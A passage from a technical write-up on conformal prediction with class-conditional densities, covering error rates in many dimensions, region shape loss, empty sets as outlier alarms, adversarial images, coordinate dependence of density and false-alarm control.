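The region depends on the density estimate, whose error has two parts. Averaging over bumps of width $h$ blurs the density. If the density is twice differentiable, the slopes on either side of a point cancel and the curvature leaves an error proportional to $h^2$. The other part is random error. About $nh^d$ examples lie within a bandwidth of a typical point, so this part is proportional to $(nh^d)^{-1/2}$. A narrower bump reduces the first part and increases the second. They balance at

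$$h\propto n^{-1/(d+4)},\qquad\text{where both are proportional to } n^{-2/(d+4)}.$$

The largest error over all points is slightly greater, by a factor that is a power of $\log n$. The table gives the rate at $n=1{,}300$, slightly more images than the average ImageNet class has, and shows how much the data must grow to halve the error.

| Features | $n^{-2/(d+4)}$ at $n=1{,}300$ | Data needed to halve the error |
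|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 8 times as much |
| 10 | 0.36 | 128 times |
| 100 | 0.87 | $2^{52}$, about $5\times10^{15}$ times |
| 2,048 | 0.993 | $2^{1026}$, about $7\times10^{308}$ times |

These figures leave out the constants, so they show only how the error changes relative to its value at one example. By this rate, 0.993 means that going from one example to 1,300 reduces the error by only 0.7 percent, not that the error is 99 percent.

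Smoother densities are easier to estimate. With $\beta$ derivatives the rate is $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, but a density over 2,048 features would need 2,048 derivatives to match the rate for two features and two derivatives. Benefiting from more than two derivatives also requires bumps that are negative in places, and the usual normal bump is positive everywhere.

With the same-data threshold, the rate at which coverage converges also depends on $d$. At the balanced bandwidth, the self-term is proportional to $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, and it shifts coverage by an amount of the same order. With more than four features, the shift shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$. With ten features, for example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples divides the shift by 1.9, compared with 3.2 for the random error of a split threshold.

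The published conditions for convergence are no help at this sample size. One of them contains $(\log n)^{16}$, which is already about $5\times10^{13}$. When the threshold is fixed by probability and there are at least two features, Cadre replaces that condition with $nh^{d+2}/\log n\to\infty$. This looks milder, but it also describes a limit, so it can't be used to judge convergence for a class the size of ImageNet's.

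### From density error to region error

Lei and colleagues turn the density rate into a rate for the region. With high probability, the volume of the points on which the estimated and target regions disagree is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\beta\gamma/(2\beta+d)}+\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The share of the class whose density lies in a band of width $\varepsilon$ near the threshold is proportional to $\varepsilon^\gamma$, and $\gamma=1$ when the density has a clear slope there. The first term comes from estimating the density, and the second from estimating a probability by a share of the sample. With $\gamma=1$ the first term always shrinks more slowly, so the region converges about as slowly as the density estimate.

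Their simulation supports this rate less strongly than they suggest. The excess area fell from about 6 to 3 between 200 and 1,000 examples, and they report that the theory predicts a factor of 1.9. But they calculated this with an exponent of 1/2. Their result gives an exponent of 1/4 for the values they name, $\beta=\gamma=1$ and two features, which predicts a factor of 1.4. With two derivatives, the predicted factor is 1.6.

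No method can avoid the slow rate in general. Rigollet and Vert (2009) proved in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* that, even with a known threshold, no estimator converges faster over a whole class of smooth densities. Their proof starts with a density that is flat at the threshold and adds many small bumps, some upwards and some downwards. The target region includes only the upward bumps, but most bumps are too small to tell from $n$ examples which direction they go. The proof covers densities with $\gamma\beta\le1$, which includes $\beta=\gamma=1$ but not two derivatives with $\gamma=1$.

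Rigollet and Vert also show that the density estimate has to be accurate only where the true density is close to the threshold. Elsewhere it can converge arbitrarily slowly, as long as it ends up on the correct side of the threshold. An outlier detector therefore doesn't need an accurate estimate of how small the density is far from the data.

### Does only the ranking matter?

The "ordering consistency" of Hechtlinger and colleagues goes further in this direction, since it concerns only the ranking of points. For a number $\Delta>0$, they ask that the set of pairs

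$$\{(x,x'):\ p(x\mid y)>p(x'\mid y)+\Delta\}$$

be close to the same set computed with $\hat p$. They describe this as much weaker than the usual requirement that the integrated squared error $\int(\hat p-p)^2$ be small.

A perfect ranking makes every acceptance region a level set of the true density, but it can still fail the formal definition. For example, dividing the standard normal density by 100 keeps the ranking perfect, but no two values of the new function differ by more than 0.004. With $\Delta=0.01$, the second set of pairs is therefore empty while the first is not, so the definition is not satisfied.

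The definition is also too lenient when $\Delta$ is larger than the threshold $t_y$. It then doesn't constrain how the estimate ranks an outlier of density zero against an ordinary point at the edge of the region, because their true densities differ by less than $\Delta$. For the standard normal class with 100 features, $\Delta$ would have to be below about $10^{-27}$ of the peak density to constrain this ranking. A definition based on density ratios would work better here.

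Ranking points is still difficult when there are many features, because the lower bound of Rigollet and Vert applies to every way of choosing a region, including methods that only rank points. If the ImageNet densities rank points well, the likely reason is that the features of each class have a simpler structure than in the worst case, since ordering consistency only describes the good ranking and doesn't explain it.

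### Separating coverage from shape

*Coverage and Shape of Conformal Highest-Density Sets* (Ohn, 2026) studies how to predict several numbers from a continuous covariate, a variable known in advance. The results below concern one value of the covariate at a time. Applying them to classification means treating the label as the covariate and the feature vector as the quantity to predict, which Ohn does not do.

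Let $A$ be any acceptance region for class $y$, let $c$ be its coverage, and write $p$ for $p(x\mid y)$ and $t$ for $t_y$. Then

$$\mathrm{vol}(A)-\mathrm{vol}(L_y)=\frac{c-(1-\alpha)}{t}+\frac1t\int_{A\triangle L_y}|p(x)-t|\,dx .$$

The first term is the effect of covering too much or too little of the class. The second is the excess mass, which is never negative and measures how far the density at the misplaced points is from the threshold. The formula follows from writing each unit of volume as $p/t+(t-p)/t$ and comparing the integrals over $A$ and $L_y$. The first part gives the difference in coverage. The second gives the excess mass, because $p<t$ at points that $A$ wrongly includes and $p\ge t$ at points that it wrongly leaves out.

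For a standard normal class with $\alpha=0.05$, the smallest region is $[-1.96,\,1.96]$, with length 3.92. Here are two regions that are too long for different reasons:

| Region | Coverage | Excess length | From coverage error | Excess mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[-2.06,\ 2.06]$ | 96.1% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| $[-2.33,\ 1.75]$ | 95.0% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

Raising the threshold corrects the first region almost completely. The second region already has exactly the right coverage, so more calibration data would not improve it. Its excess length comes from ranking points near $-2.3$ above points near 1.9.

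Ohn defines the shape loss as the region's volume minus that of the smallest region with the same coverage. If the estimate is within $r$ of the true density everywhere near the threshold, the shape loss is at most of order $r^2$. If, relative to the level set of equal coverage, the region wrongly includes $x$ and wrongly excludes $x'$, then the estimate ranks $x$ above $x'$ although $p(x)$ is smaller than $p(x')$. Because the estimate is off by at most $r$ at each point, the two true densities differ by at most $2r$. All misplaced points therefore have densities within $2r$ of the threshold. Their total volume is of order $r$, and each contributes an amount of order $r$ to the shape loss.

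In the normal example, suppose the density estimate is 0.005 too high near the right edge and 0.005 too low near the left. The region then shifts right by about 0.04, and the shape loss is 0.004. Doubling the error to 0.01 raises the shape loss to 0.015, about four times as large.

The result requires the density to be smooth, defined on a bounded space, and neither flat nor too steep near the threshold. A logarithmic factor can appear where two separate parts of the region merge. Away from the threshold, the estimate only has to stay within a small fixed distance of the true density, and it may first be transformed by any increasing function. This result is the closest thing to a theorem supporting ordering consistency.

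Because the shape loss depends on the square of the density error, it shrinks at the rate $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, apart from logarithms. This helps considerably with few features. With two features, halving the shape loss takes 2.8 times as much data, compared with 8 times for halving the density error. With 2,048 features, halving the shape loss takes $2^{513}$ times as much. The squared rate may also explain why the excess area in the simulation by Lei and colleagues shrank by a factor of 2.0, when their rate predicts 1.6. Coverage there was nearly exact, so almost all the excess was excess mass, for which the squared rate predicts a factor of about 2.4. Two sample sizes are too few to tell which rate applies.

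An estimate can have a large squared error and still give a perfect region if all its errors are far from the threshold and on the correct side. But a small squared error does not guarantee the rate $r^2$, because the estimate has to be accurate at every point near the threshold and not merely on average. Ohn constructs an estimate that is too high by $\delta$ in a thin shell around half of the region's boundary and too low by $\delta$ around the other half. A thinner shell reduces the average error but moves the boundary just as far. For densities with two derivatives, a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ can therefore produce a shape loss of order $\varepsilon^{8/5}$. At $\varepsilon=0.001$ this is about 16 times $\varepsilon^2$, leaving out constants.

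Coverage is harder to control with a continuous covariate than with separate classes. A single threshold for all covariate values corrects coverage only on average, so Ohn proposes estimating the coverage near each value. A class with its own calibration set doesn't need this local estimate, because all its examples have the same label.

Ohn tested the theory on three simulated models with two or five numbers to predict and a coverage target of 90 percent. Overall coverage was close to 90 percent for every method, but the shapes of the sets differed greatly. In two of the models with five numbers to predict, the standard sets had shape losses many times the volume of the smallest sets, partly because the smallest sets were tiny for some covariate values. When Ohn calibrated coverage locally, a neural network gave a smaller shape loss in five of the six settings than an estimate that provably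 attains the best possible rate. Worst-case rates are evidently a poor guide to which estimate will do best on particular data, so the ImageNet densities could also work better than expected from the table of rates.

### Reusing the data with a simpler score

Reusing the training data does much less harm when the score has fewer quantities to estimate. Lin and colleagues reuse it in MMDCP, whose score needs only the mean and variance of each feature in the class. They compute these from all $n$ examples of the class, then rank the new input's score among the scores of the same examples. They call this full conformal prediction, but they leave the new input out of the means and variances. They acknowledge that the scores are therefore not exchangeable, so the exact guarantee no longer holds.

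To assess the damage, they compare the resulting p-value $\hat p_y$ with an ideal p-value $p_y^{*}$ that uses the true means and variances and is exactly valid. For any $a\ge2$, they state that

$$|\hat p_y-p_y^{*}|<4\left(\sqrt a+\frac{2a}{3}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-2n^{-a}$. The rate is nearly $n^{-1/2}$ with any number of features, but the constant is large. With $a=2$ and 1,000 examples, the bound is about 0.91, and p-values only range from 0 to 1. Below about 810 examples it exceeds 1 and is empty. It takes roughly 650,000 examples per class to bring it down to 0.05.

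Their assumptions are that the features stay bounded, that no feature's variance in a class approaches zero, and that the correlation matrix satisfies a condition which, in its standard form, prevents the features from being too strongly correlated overall. None of these limits the number of features relative to the number of examples, but such a limit is necessary. Suppose the features are independent and uniformly distributed. The estimated means and variances fit the training examples slightly better than they fit new inputs, so new inputs get larger distances. The difference is about $3.1\sqrt d/n$ standard deviations of the score. With 1,000 features and 1,000 examples, this is 0.1 standard deviations, which raises a miss rate of 5 percent to about 6 percent. With a million features and still only 1,000 examples, the method would reject about 93 percent of ordinary inputs. The difference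 vanishes only if $d$ grows more slowly than $n^2$.

The bound on p-values implies only that coverage approaches $1-\alpha$, and coverage can remain slightly below that level. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ once $n$ is large enough. Still, the calculation is more encouraging than the result for the kernel estimate, whose self-term ruins coverage with 100 features and 1,000 examples.

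The practical loss was also small in simulations. In one, Lin and colleagues generated four classes with 1,000 features and 1,000 training examples each, and outliers with the same centre as one class but a larger variance. MMDCP detected all the outliers and covered 95.0 percent of ordinary inputs, compared with 95.9 percent for the ideal version. In a test with a single class, it detected 99.6 percent of outliers and covered 98.5 percent of ordinary inputs, compared with 98.8 percent for the ideal version. These figures include a correction for testing many inputs at once, so they do not measure the coverage of the plain threshold. The outliers were also easy to detect with this score, which sums the squared deviations of all 1,000 features, so moderate increases in each add up to a large one.

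The two real datasets are small: one has 199 wheat seeds of three varieties, with seven measurements each, and the other has 600 artificial time series in six categories. MMDCP gave every outlier in both datasets the empty set. For ordinary inputs, coverage was 97.5 percent on the seeds and 94.5 percent on the time series, with averages of about 1.4 and 1.5 labels per set. With 70 percent of the data used for training, each class had only about 46 examples in the seed data and 70 in the time series. That is far too few for the theoretical bound to apply, so the good results support the method on these data but not the theory.

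### When the number of classes grows

So far the number of classes $K$ has been fixed. Hechtlinger and colleagues briefly consider what happens if it grows with the data. They add up the errors of all classes and obtain a remainder of order

$$\sum_{y=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_yh_y^d}}+\sum_{y=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\log n_y}{n_y}\right)^{2/(d+4)},$$

where $h_y$ is the bandwidth for class $y$. Marginal coverage converges if this remainder tends to zero.

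Summing the errors over classes makes the requirement far too strict. With $K$ equally common classes and $N$ training examples in total, $n_y=N/K$. If there are two features, each class contributes an error of about $(K/N)^{1/3}$ at the balanced bandwidth, ignoring logarithms. The sum is $K(K/N)^{1/3}$, which tends to zero only if $N$ is much larger than $K^4$. For 1,000 classes, this means far more than $10^{12}$ examples, whereas ImageNet has 1.2 million.

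But marginal coverage is an average over inputs, so each class's error should be weighted by the class's frequency $p(y)$, a factor missing from their proof. With $K$ equally common classes, each weight is $1/K$ and the sum becomes an average. The remainder is then $(K/N)^{1/3}$, so $N$ only has to be much larger than $K$. The number of examples per class still has to grow, but it can grow more slowly than the number of classes.

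Unequal classes do not change this. A class with frequency $p(y)$ has about $Np(y)$ examples, and if the same constants apply to every class, the weighted error is at most of order

$$\sum_{y=1}^{K}p(y)\,\{N\,p(y)\}^{-2/(d+4)}\ \le\ \left(\frac KN\right)^{2/(d+4)},$$

with equality when all classes are equally common. Small classes have larger errors, but they also count for less. Hechtlinger and colleagues propose weakening their condition by never predicting classes with few examples, which would leave those classes with no coverage at all. With the correct weights, marginal coverage can converge without this step.

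The condition on shared constants is restrictive because each new class brings a new density. If later classes have increasingly sharp peaks or increasingly flat stretches near their thresholds, their errors may not shrink even as their samples grow. The weights also don't offset the effect of many features on the rate, which is still 0.993 with 2,048 features and 1,300 examples per class. A split threshold avoids both problems for coverage, since its guarantee holds in every class for any $K$ and any density.

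For the size of the prediction sets, however, a sum over classes is correct. Lin and colleagues bound the average difference in size between their sets and the ideal ones by adding up a term for each class. Weighting these terms by class frequency would not be justified, because every class can add a wrong label to the same input. If each of 1,000 regions takes in an extra 0.1 percent of all inputs, the average set gains one label, even though coverage may be exactly right.

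## What an empty set says about an unfamiliar input

The method limits how often ordinary inputs get the empty set, but it does not ensure that outliers get it. The limit follows in one step. An empty set omits every label, including the true one, so for an input of class $y$

$$P\{C(X)=\varnothing\mid Y=y\}\ \le\ P\{y\notin C(X)\mid Y=y\}\ \le\ \alpha .$$

Averaging over the classes gives the same bound for any mixture of them. Like the coverage guarantee it follows from, the bound is exact with split thresholds and only asymptotic with same-data thresholds.

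The two sides of the first inequality differ by the share of inputs that get only wrong labels. When Hechtlinger and colleagues set $\alpha$ so that half of the ImageNet validation images had their true label in the prediction set, 25.2 percent of the images got the empty set and 24.8 percent got only wrong labels. On the familiar CelebA faces, almost all the sets that missed the true label were empty, so the false alarm rate was close to $\alpha$.

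### No bound on detection

The detection rate is the probability that an outlier lands outside all the acceptance regions, so it depends on where the outliers are. The two normal classes with means 0 and 4 accept $[-1.96,\,1.96]$ and $[2.04,\,5.96]$ at $\alpha=0.05$. Here are the detection rates for four kinds of outlier, each normally distributed:

| Outliers | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Mean 12, standard deviation 1 | practically 100% |
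| Mean 6, standard deviation 1 | 51.6% |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 | 6.4% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | less than 0.01% |

The outliers in the last row get the empty set less often than ordinary inputs of the first class, which get it 2.9 percent of the time. These outliers cluster more tightly around the class centre than the class itself does, and the method treats that as a good fit.

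No rule can guarantee detection without assumptions about the outliers. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) cites a proof that no test can distinguish a known distribution from an unspecified outlier distribution better than chance.

If outliers are rare, an empty set isn't strong evidence that an input is an outlier, even when the detection rate is good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers, the method detects 90 percent of them, and 5 percent of ordinary inputs get the empty set. There are then 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15 percent of the empty sets belong to outliers. If the false alarm rate were 1 percent and the detection rate stayed the same, the share would be 48 percent. In practice, lowering $\alpha$ to reduce false alarms would also reduce the detection rate somewhat.

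### One test in place of many

An input gets the empty set exactly when every class's conformal p-value is at most $\alpha$. The method therefore amounts to a single test on the largest of them:

$$u(x)=\max_y\,p_y(x),\qquad C(x)=\varnothing\iff u(x)\le\alpha .$$

The hypothesis is that $x$ comes from one of the training classes. If $x$ comes from class $y$, then $u(x)$ is at least $p_y(x)$, which is $\alpha$ or below with probability at most $\alpha$. So $u(x)$ is a valid p-value for the hypothesis, whichever class $x$ comes from. Shafer and Vovk call $u(x)$ credibility.

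Because $u(x)$ is the maximum p-value over the classes, one small class can disable the alarm. A class with $n$ calibration examples cannot give a p-value below $1/(n+1)$, so the smallest class sets a floor for $u(x)$. If 999 classes have 1,000 calibration examples each and the last has 15, the last class's p-value is always at least $1/16 = 0.0625$. At $\alpha=0.05$, every prediction set then includes that class, and none is empty. A user should check for this before relying on the alarm. Removing the small class restores the alarm, but members of that class may then trigger it.

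Small calibration sets may also explain a result in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026). A conformal test detected outliers well on Colored MNIST, with roughly 600 calibration examples per class, but failed on Stanford Dogs and MVTec, which have only 1,394 and 1,319 training images in total. The paper suggests coarse p-values as the cause, because the same network detected outliers much better with a different score.

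### Noise, paintings and a boxing match

Hechtlinger and colleagues tested their ImageNet classifier on three kinds of picture that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. They used a different $\alpha$ each time, which greatly affects what the results mean.

| Pictures | $\alpha$ | Empty sets | Ordinary images with an empty set | Detection rate, 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.01 | 100 of 100 | about 1% at most | 97% |
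| Jackson Pollock paintings | 0.5 | 11 of 11 | about 25% | 76% |
| Ali and Liston, 1965 | 0.55 | 1 of 1 | probably a little over 25% | 5% |

The last column assumes that the pictures are a random sample of their kind. If all $m$ pictures get the empty set, the detection rate could be as low as $0.05^{1/m}$, and this result would still occur one time in twenty.

The noise test is the strongest of the three. Even at $\alpha=0.01$, where the acceptance regions are large, none of the 100 images fell in the region of any of the 1,000 classes. But noise is an easy case. Inception-v4, the ordinary classifier used for comparison, also gave it low probabilities. Its top class, "Kite", had an average probability of 0.084, and its top five classes together had 0.196. A cutoff on the posterior might have caught many of these images too.

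The paintings better illustrate the difference between density and posterior, since Inception-v4 gave 7 of the 11 a probability above 0.5 for classes such as "Coil", "Ant" and "Spider Web". It is unlikely that all 11 got the empty set by chance. If paintings got it as often as ordinary images do, and independently of one another, this would happen about three times in ten million. However, a user who chose $\alpha=0.5$ to detect the paintings would also get no answer for a quarter of ordinary photographs.

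The boxing photograph shows Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston, and ImageNet has no class for boxing. Inception-v4 classified it as "Volleyball" with probability 0.38. Hechtlinger and colleagues report the empty set "with $\alpha$ as low as 0.55", which suggests that the photograph got at least one label at lower settings. If so, its largest p-value was close to 0.55, and in some class it had a higher density than about half of that class's own images. The empty set is weak evidence that the photograph is unfamiliar, because at this setting the method also returns it for about one ordinary image in four. Even if the method returned the empty set for every unfamiliar image, that result would be only about four times as likely for an unfamiliar image as for an ordinary one. Choosing $\alpha$ by looking for the lowest value that gives the empty set for this photograph weakens the evidence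 further.

They also show the first 20 images of the ImageNet validation set at $\alpha=0.7$, all from known classes. Nine got the empty set, including a sea snake, a bakery and a grey whale. Nine got sets that included the true label, and two got only a wrong label (an alp was labeled "Ski" and a cradle "Sleeping Bag"). At settings like this, empty sets are common even for ordinary photographs of known classes.

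### Faces in unfamiliar poses

The IMDB-Wiki photographs, on which the gender classifier's accuracy fell to 57.7 percent, were unfamiliar in another way. The labels still applied, so the photographs were not outliers in the sense of belonging to no training class. Li and colleagues call this a covariate shift, as opposed to a semantic shift, in which new classes appear.

A user cannot tell from an empty set which of the two has occurred. An empty set was still a sensible answer for the faces, because the plain classifier had become little better than guessing. When $1-\alpha$ was small, the method made few wrong predictions but returned many empty sets. But Li and colleagues point out that users often want a model to cope with a change of hospital or camera, and flagging every such input defeats that purpose.

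For a shifted input, the important question is whether the classifier gets it wrong, and a model can learn to predict this from a modest number of new labels. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, split a small labelled sample from the new population in two. One half trains an "audit" model to predict where the old classifier fails. The other half calibrates prediction sets that use the audit model's output. This restores marginal coverage in the new population, which densities from the old data do not guarantee.

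### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Hechtlinger and colleagues attacked the first 200 validation images that the network ResNet50 classified correctly. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, here chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of prediction sets that contained the true label and the adversarial label.

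| Attack | True, $\alpha=0.5$ | Adversarial, $\alpha=0.5$ | True, $\alpha=0.25$ | Adversarial, $\alpha=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (untargeted) | 51.0 | 38.5 | 77.0 | 68.0 |
| FGSM (untargeted) | 49.5 | 37.5 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| L-BFGS-B (targeted) | 0.0 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| PGD (targeted) | 10.5 | 9.5 | 43.0 | 25.5 |

The untargeted attacks produced few alarms. At $\alpha=0.25$, at least 45 percent of the DeepFool sets must have contained both labels, since one label appeared in 77 percent of the sets and the other in 68 percent. Such a set signals ambiguity, which is better than a confident mistake. The true label also appeared at about the target rate of $1-\alpha$, but the attacks may still have made it appear less often than before. ResNet50 had already classified the 200 images correctly, so they were probably easier than average, and the table has no figures for them before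 the attack.

The targeted attacks changed the images more. Hechtlinger and colleagues say most of the resulting sets were empty. That fits the figures for L-BFGS-B, but at $\alpha=0.25$ at least 43 percent of the PGD sets contained a label.

These attacks changed images until ResNet50 classified them differently, without targeting the density rule. An attacker who knew the method could instead adjust the image to raise $\hat p(x\mid y)$ for a chosen wrong class until it passed the threshold. The usual gradient methods would apply, because both the network and a kernel density estimate with Gaussian kernels are differentiable. The coverage guarantee does not protect against this, because an altered image is not a random draw from its class. The table therefore shows that attacks designed to fool ResNet50 often fail against this method, but it has no results for attacks designed to fool the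 method itself.

### Why the densest point can be an outlier

Even a perfect density estimate can miss an obvious outlier when there are many features. Take a class with 2,048 independent standard normal features. Its density is highest at the centre, where every feature is zero. But an example's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 2,048 squares that each average 1, so nearly all examples lie at a distance close to $\sqrt{2048}\approx45.3$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The chance that an example lies within 40 of the centre is less than one in $10^{12}$, yet the density at the centre is about $10^{445}$ times as high as at a typical example.

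The density rule with $\alpha=0.05$ accepts everything within radius 46.4 of the centre, including the empty interior. An input at the centre gets the label, with the highest possible p-value, although no real example would appear there. Kernel and nearest-neighbour estimates have the same problem, because the centre is closer to every example (about 45) than the examples are to one another (about 64).

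Real features are correlated, so the effect is smaller than in this example, but it does occur. For instance, plain Mahalanobis detectors accepted the black images.

One response is to refuse inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. Le Lan and Dinh describe such a typicality test, which accepts an input if its log density is close to the average log density of the distribution. Used on a single input, the condition is

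$$\big|\log p(x\mid y)-m_y\big|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $m_y$ is the average log density for class $y$. A conformal version could take the negative of the left side as its score and set the cutoff on a calibration set. As long as $m_y$ came from other data, the coverage guarantee would still hold. In the example the acceptance region becomes a shell between about 43.9 and 46.6 from the centre, which excludes the centre and still covers 95 percent of the class.

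A test based on the shell also misses some unfamiliar inputs. An input with the value 45.3 in one feature and zero in all the others lies inside the shell, though a standard normal feature practically never reaches 10. Density and typicality both miss this input because, for this class, they depend only on distance from the centre.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a method that uses more of the information. The method trains a generative model to turn normally distributed noise into data, maps a new input back to noise, and tests whether the resulting values look like draws from a normal distribution. Such a test should reject both the centre and the input with a single large feature, because 2,047 or more zeros do not look like normal draws.

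### Density depends on the coordinates

Density measures probability per unit of volume, so it changes when a transformation stretches some regions and compresses others. If $u=f(x)$ is an invertible change of coordinates in one dimension, then

$$p_U(u)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces $f'(x)$. A linear change of variables divides every density by the same number, so it preserves the ranking of points, but a nonlinear one can reorder them.

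Suppose a laboratory measures a concentration whose logarithm is standard normal. If it uses the density of the logarithm, the region with 95 percent coverage contains concentrations from 0.14 to 7.10. If it uses the density of the concentration itself, the region runs from 0.026 to 5.19. A sample at 6 therefore triggers an alarm only on the plain scale, and a sample at 0.05 only on the logarithmic scale. Both versions use exact densities and cover exactly 95 percent of ordinary samples, so the laboratory cannot determine from the data which scale is right.

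In the extreme case the ranking disappears. If the input $x$ is standard normal and $u=\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $x$, then $f'(x)$ equals the normal density, so $p_U(u)=1$ everywhere between 0 and 1. The threshold is also 1, so every input reaches it and even $x=12$ gets the label. An estimated density would not be perfectly flat, but its low points would be due to chance variation in the sample, as with the uniform class discussed earlier.

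Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. In one dimension, for any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, a transformation with slope $p_X(x)/s(x)$ makes the new density at each point equal to $s(x)$. With more features, transforming one of them is enough. A change of coordinates can therefore give outliers high density and ordinary inputs low density without losing any information about the input.

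They also show that fixing the overall distribution doesn't help. With at least two features, a transformation can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. This limits the guarantees of methods that map data to Gaussian noise.

One of their examples uses the colours of single pixels. Almost all the pixels are shades of black spread over a fairly large volume of colour space, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A density rule flags only the dark grey pixels. It misses the white ones, which stand out to the eye, because they occupy so little volume that their density equals that of the black ones. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives further examples in which a density-based search fails after a change of variables.

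Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely design inputs to mislead a density estimate, but they argue that cameras, image processing and networks all determine the data's coordinates, which are usually chosen for reasons unrelated to outliers. The density-based classifier uses the coordinates from the last hidden layer of Xception. Coverage holds for any coordinates chosen independently of the calibration data, but changing the coordinates may completely change which inputs get the empty set.

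### The same failures in generative models

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues observed this problem in practice before this analysis, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a generative network that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, and house numbers from SVHN averaged 2.389. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means the density of a typical house number was about $10^{994}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A density threshold that accepted 95 percent of the photographs would have accepted nearly all the house numbers.

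The same happened with handwritten digits under a model of clothing images (1.833 bits against 2.958) and with house numbers under a model of faces. It also happened with two other kinds of generative model. In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

Both failures of density may contribute. Glow maps an image to noise, and its log density is the log density of that noise plus a term for how much the map stretches space around the image. The house numbers had slightly lower noise densities than the photographs, as they should, but the stretching term more than offset this. The problem remained when Nalisnick and colleagues restricted the network so that this term was the same for every image. For such networks, they traced it to the means and variances of the two collections. In the class with 2,048 features, for example, outliers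 with the same mean and half the standard deviation lie about 23 from the centre, well inside the accepted ball, and the density rule detects none of them.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several alternatives to typicality. One lowers the score where an ensemble of models disagrees about the density. Others correct for an image's simplicity or compare its density with a second density, an approach that belongs with the scores in the next section. The paper criticizes these methods for reducing the model's evidence to one or a few numbers. Its own method keeps the responses of every part of the model but judges batches of inputs, whereas a prediction set concerns a single input.

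Ding and colleagues reply that density works if the features are good. Their class-conditional diffusion density, computed on features from a vision transformer, reached an average AUROC of 96.35 percent with ImageNet as the ordinary data, the best result among the methods they compared. AUROC is the probability that a random ordinary input scores as more ordinary than a random outlier, so guessing gives 50 percent. Järve and colleagues similarly found that densities of ResNet-18 features mostly performed comparably to leading detectors, and concluded that the usefulness of density depends on the space in which it is computed.

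The results were worse for convolutional networks such as Xception. With 2,048 features from ResNet50d, Ding and colleagues' density reached 84.1 percent, against 88.3 for the Mahalanobis distance and 89.7 for nearest neighbours. They suggest that the larger number of features may require a more powerful density model.

It is unclear whether a better density estimate makes a better detector. Ding and colleagues found that diffusion models of DINOv2 features detected outliers better when they fit ordinary images more closely. Li and colleagues found the opposite with Gaussian densities of ResNet-50 features. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, the fit got worse but detection kept improving.

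Li and colleagues give a simple example in which a wrong model detects outliers better than the true density. Ordinary inputs follow $N(0,1)$ and outliers follow $N(2,1)$. Scoring inputs by the true density gives an AUROC of 85.5 percent. A model that wrongly places the centre of the ordinary data far to the left treats larger numbers as more unusual, and its AUROC is 92.1 percent. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the wrong model detects 63.9 percent of outliers and the true density detects 51.6 percent, because half of the true density's false alarms fall in the left tail, where there are hardly any outliers. If the outliers followed $N(-2,1)$ instead, the wrong model would detect almost none of them.

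### Measuring a detector with a finite test set

Theory cannot give the detection rate, so a user has to measure it, and both the false alarm rate and the detection rate are then uncertain. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies the false alarm rate of a test with a single reference class. Once the calibration set is fixed, this rate follows a Beta distribution, like the coverage of a single class. With 100 calibration examples and $\alpha=0.1$, it exceeds 15 percent for about one calibration set in 18. With 1,600 examples and the same $\alpha$, it exceeds 12 percent for about one in 200. The rate varies more relative to $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small. At $\alpha=0.01$ and 1,600 examples, it still exceeds 1.5 percent for about 3 percent of calibration sets.

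Bates and colleagues correct for this by raising the p-values. The corrected values are valid for every $\alpha$ at once, except in a share $\delta$ of calibration sets, where the user chooses $\delta$ in advance. The user can therefore look at the results before choosing a cutoff and still have a valid bound on the false alarm rate. With 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.1$, one version of the correction raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, and raises 0.025 to 0.038. Without the correction, a bound for one value of $\alpha$ doesn't cover a search like the one that may have produced the 0.55 for the boxing photograph.

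A user who has to follow up every alarm may care more about the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the expected share. It sorts the p-values of $m$ new inputs, finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest is at most $r\alpha/m$, and flags those $r$ inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds for conformal p-values even though they all depend on the same calibration set. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) adds simultaneous upper bounds on the actual share of false alarms.

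The procedure needs a lot of calibration data when outliers are rare. Flagging a single input out of 1,000 at $\alpha=0.1$ requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, which takes at least 9,999 calibration examples. If ten inputs all get the lowest possible p-value, 999 examples are enough.

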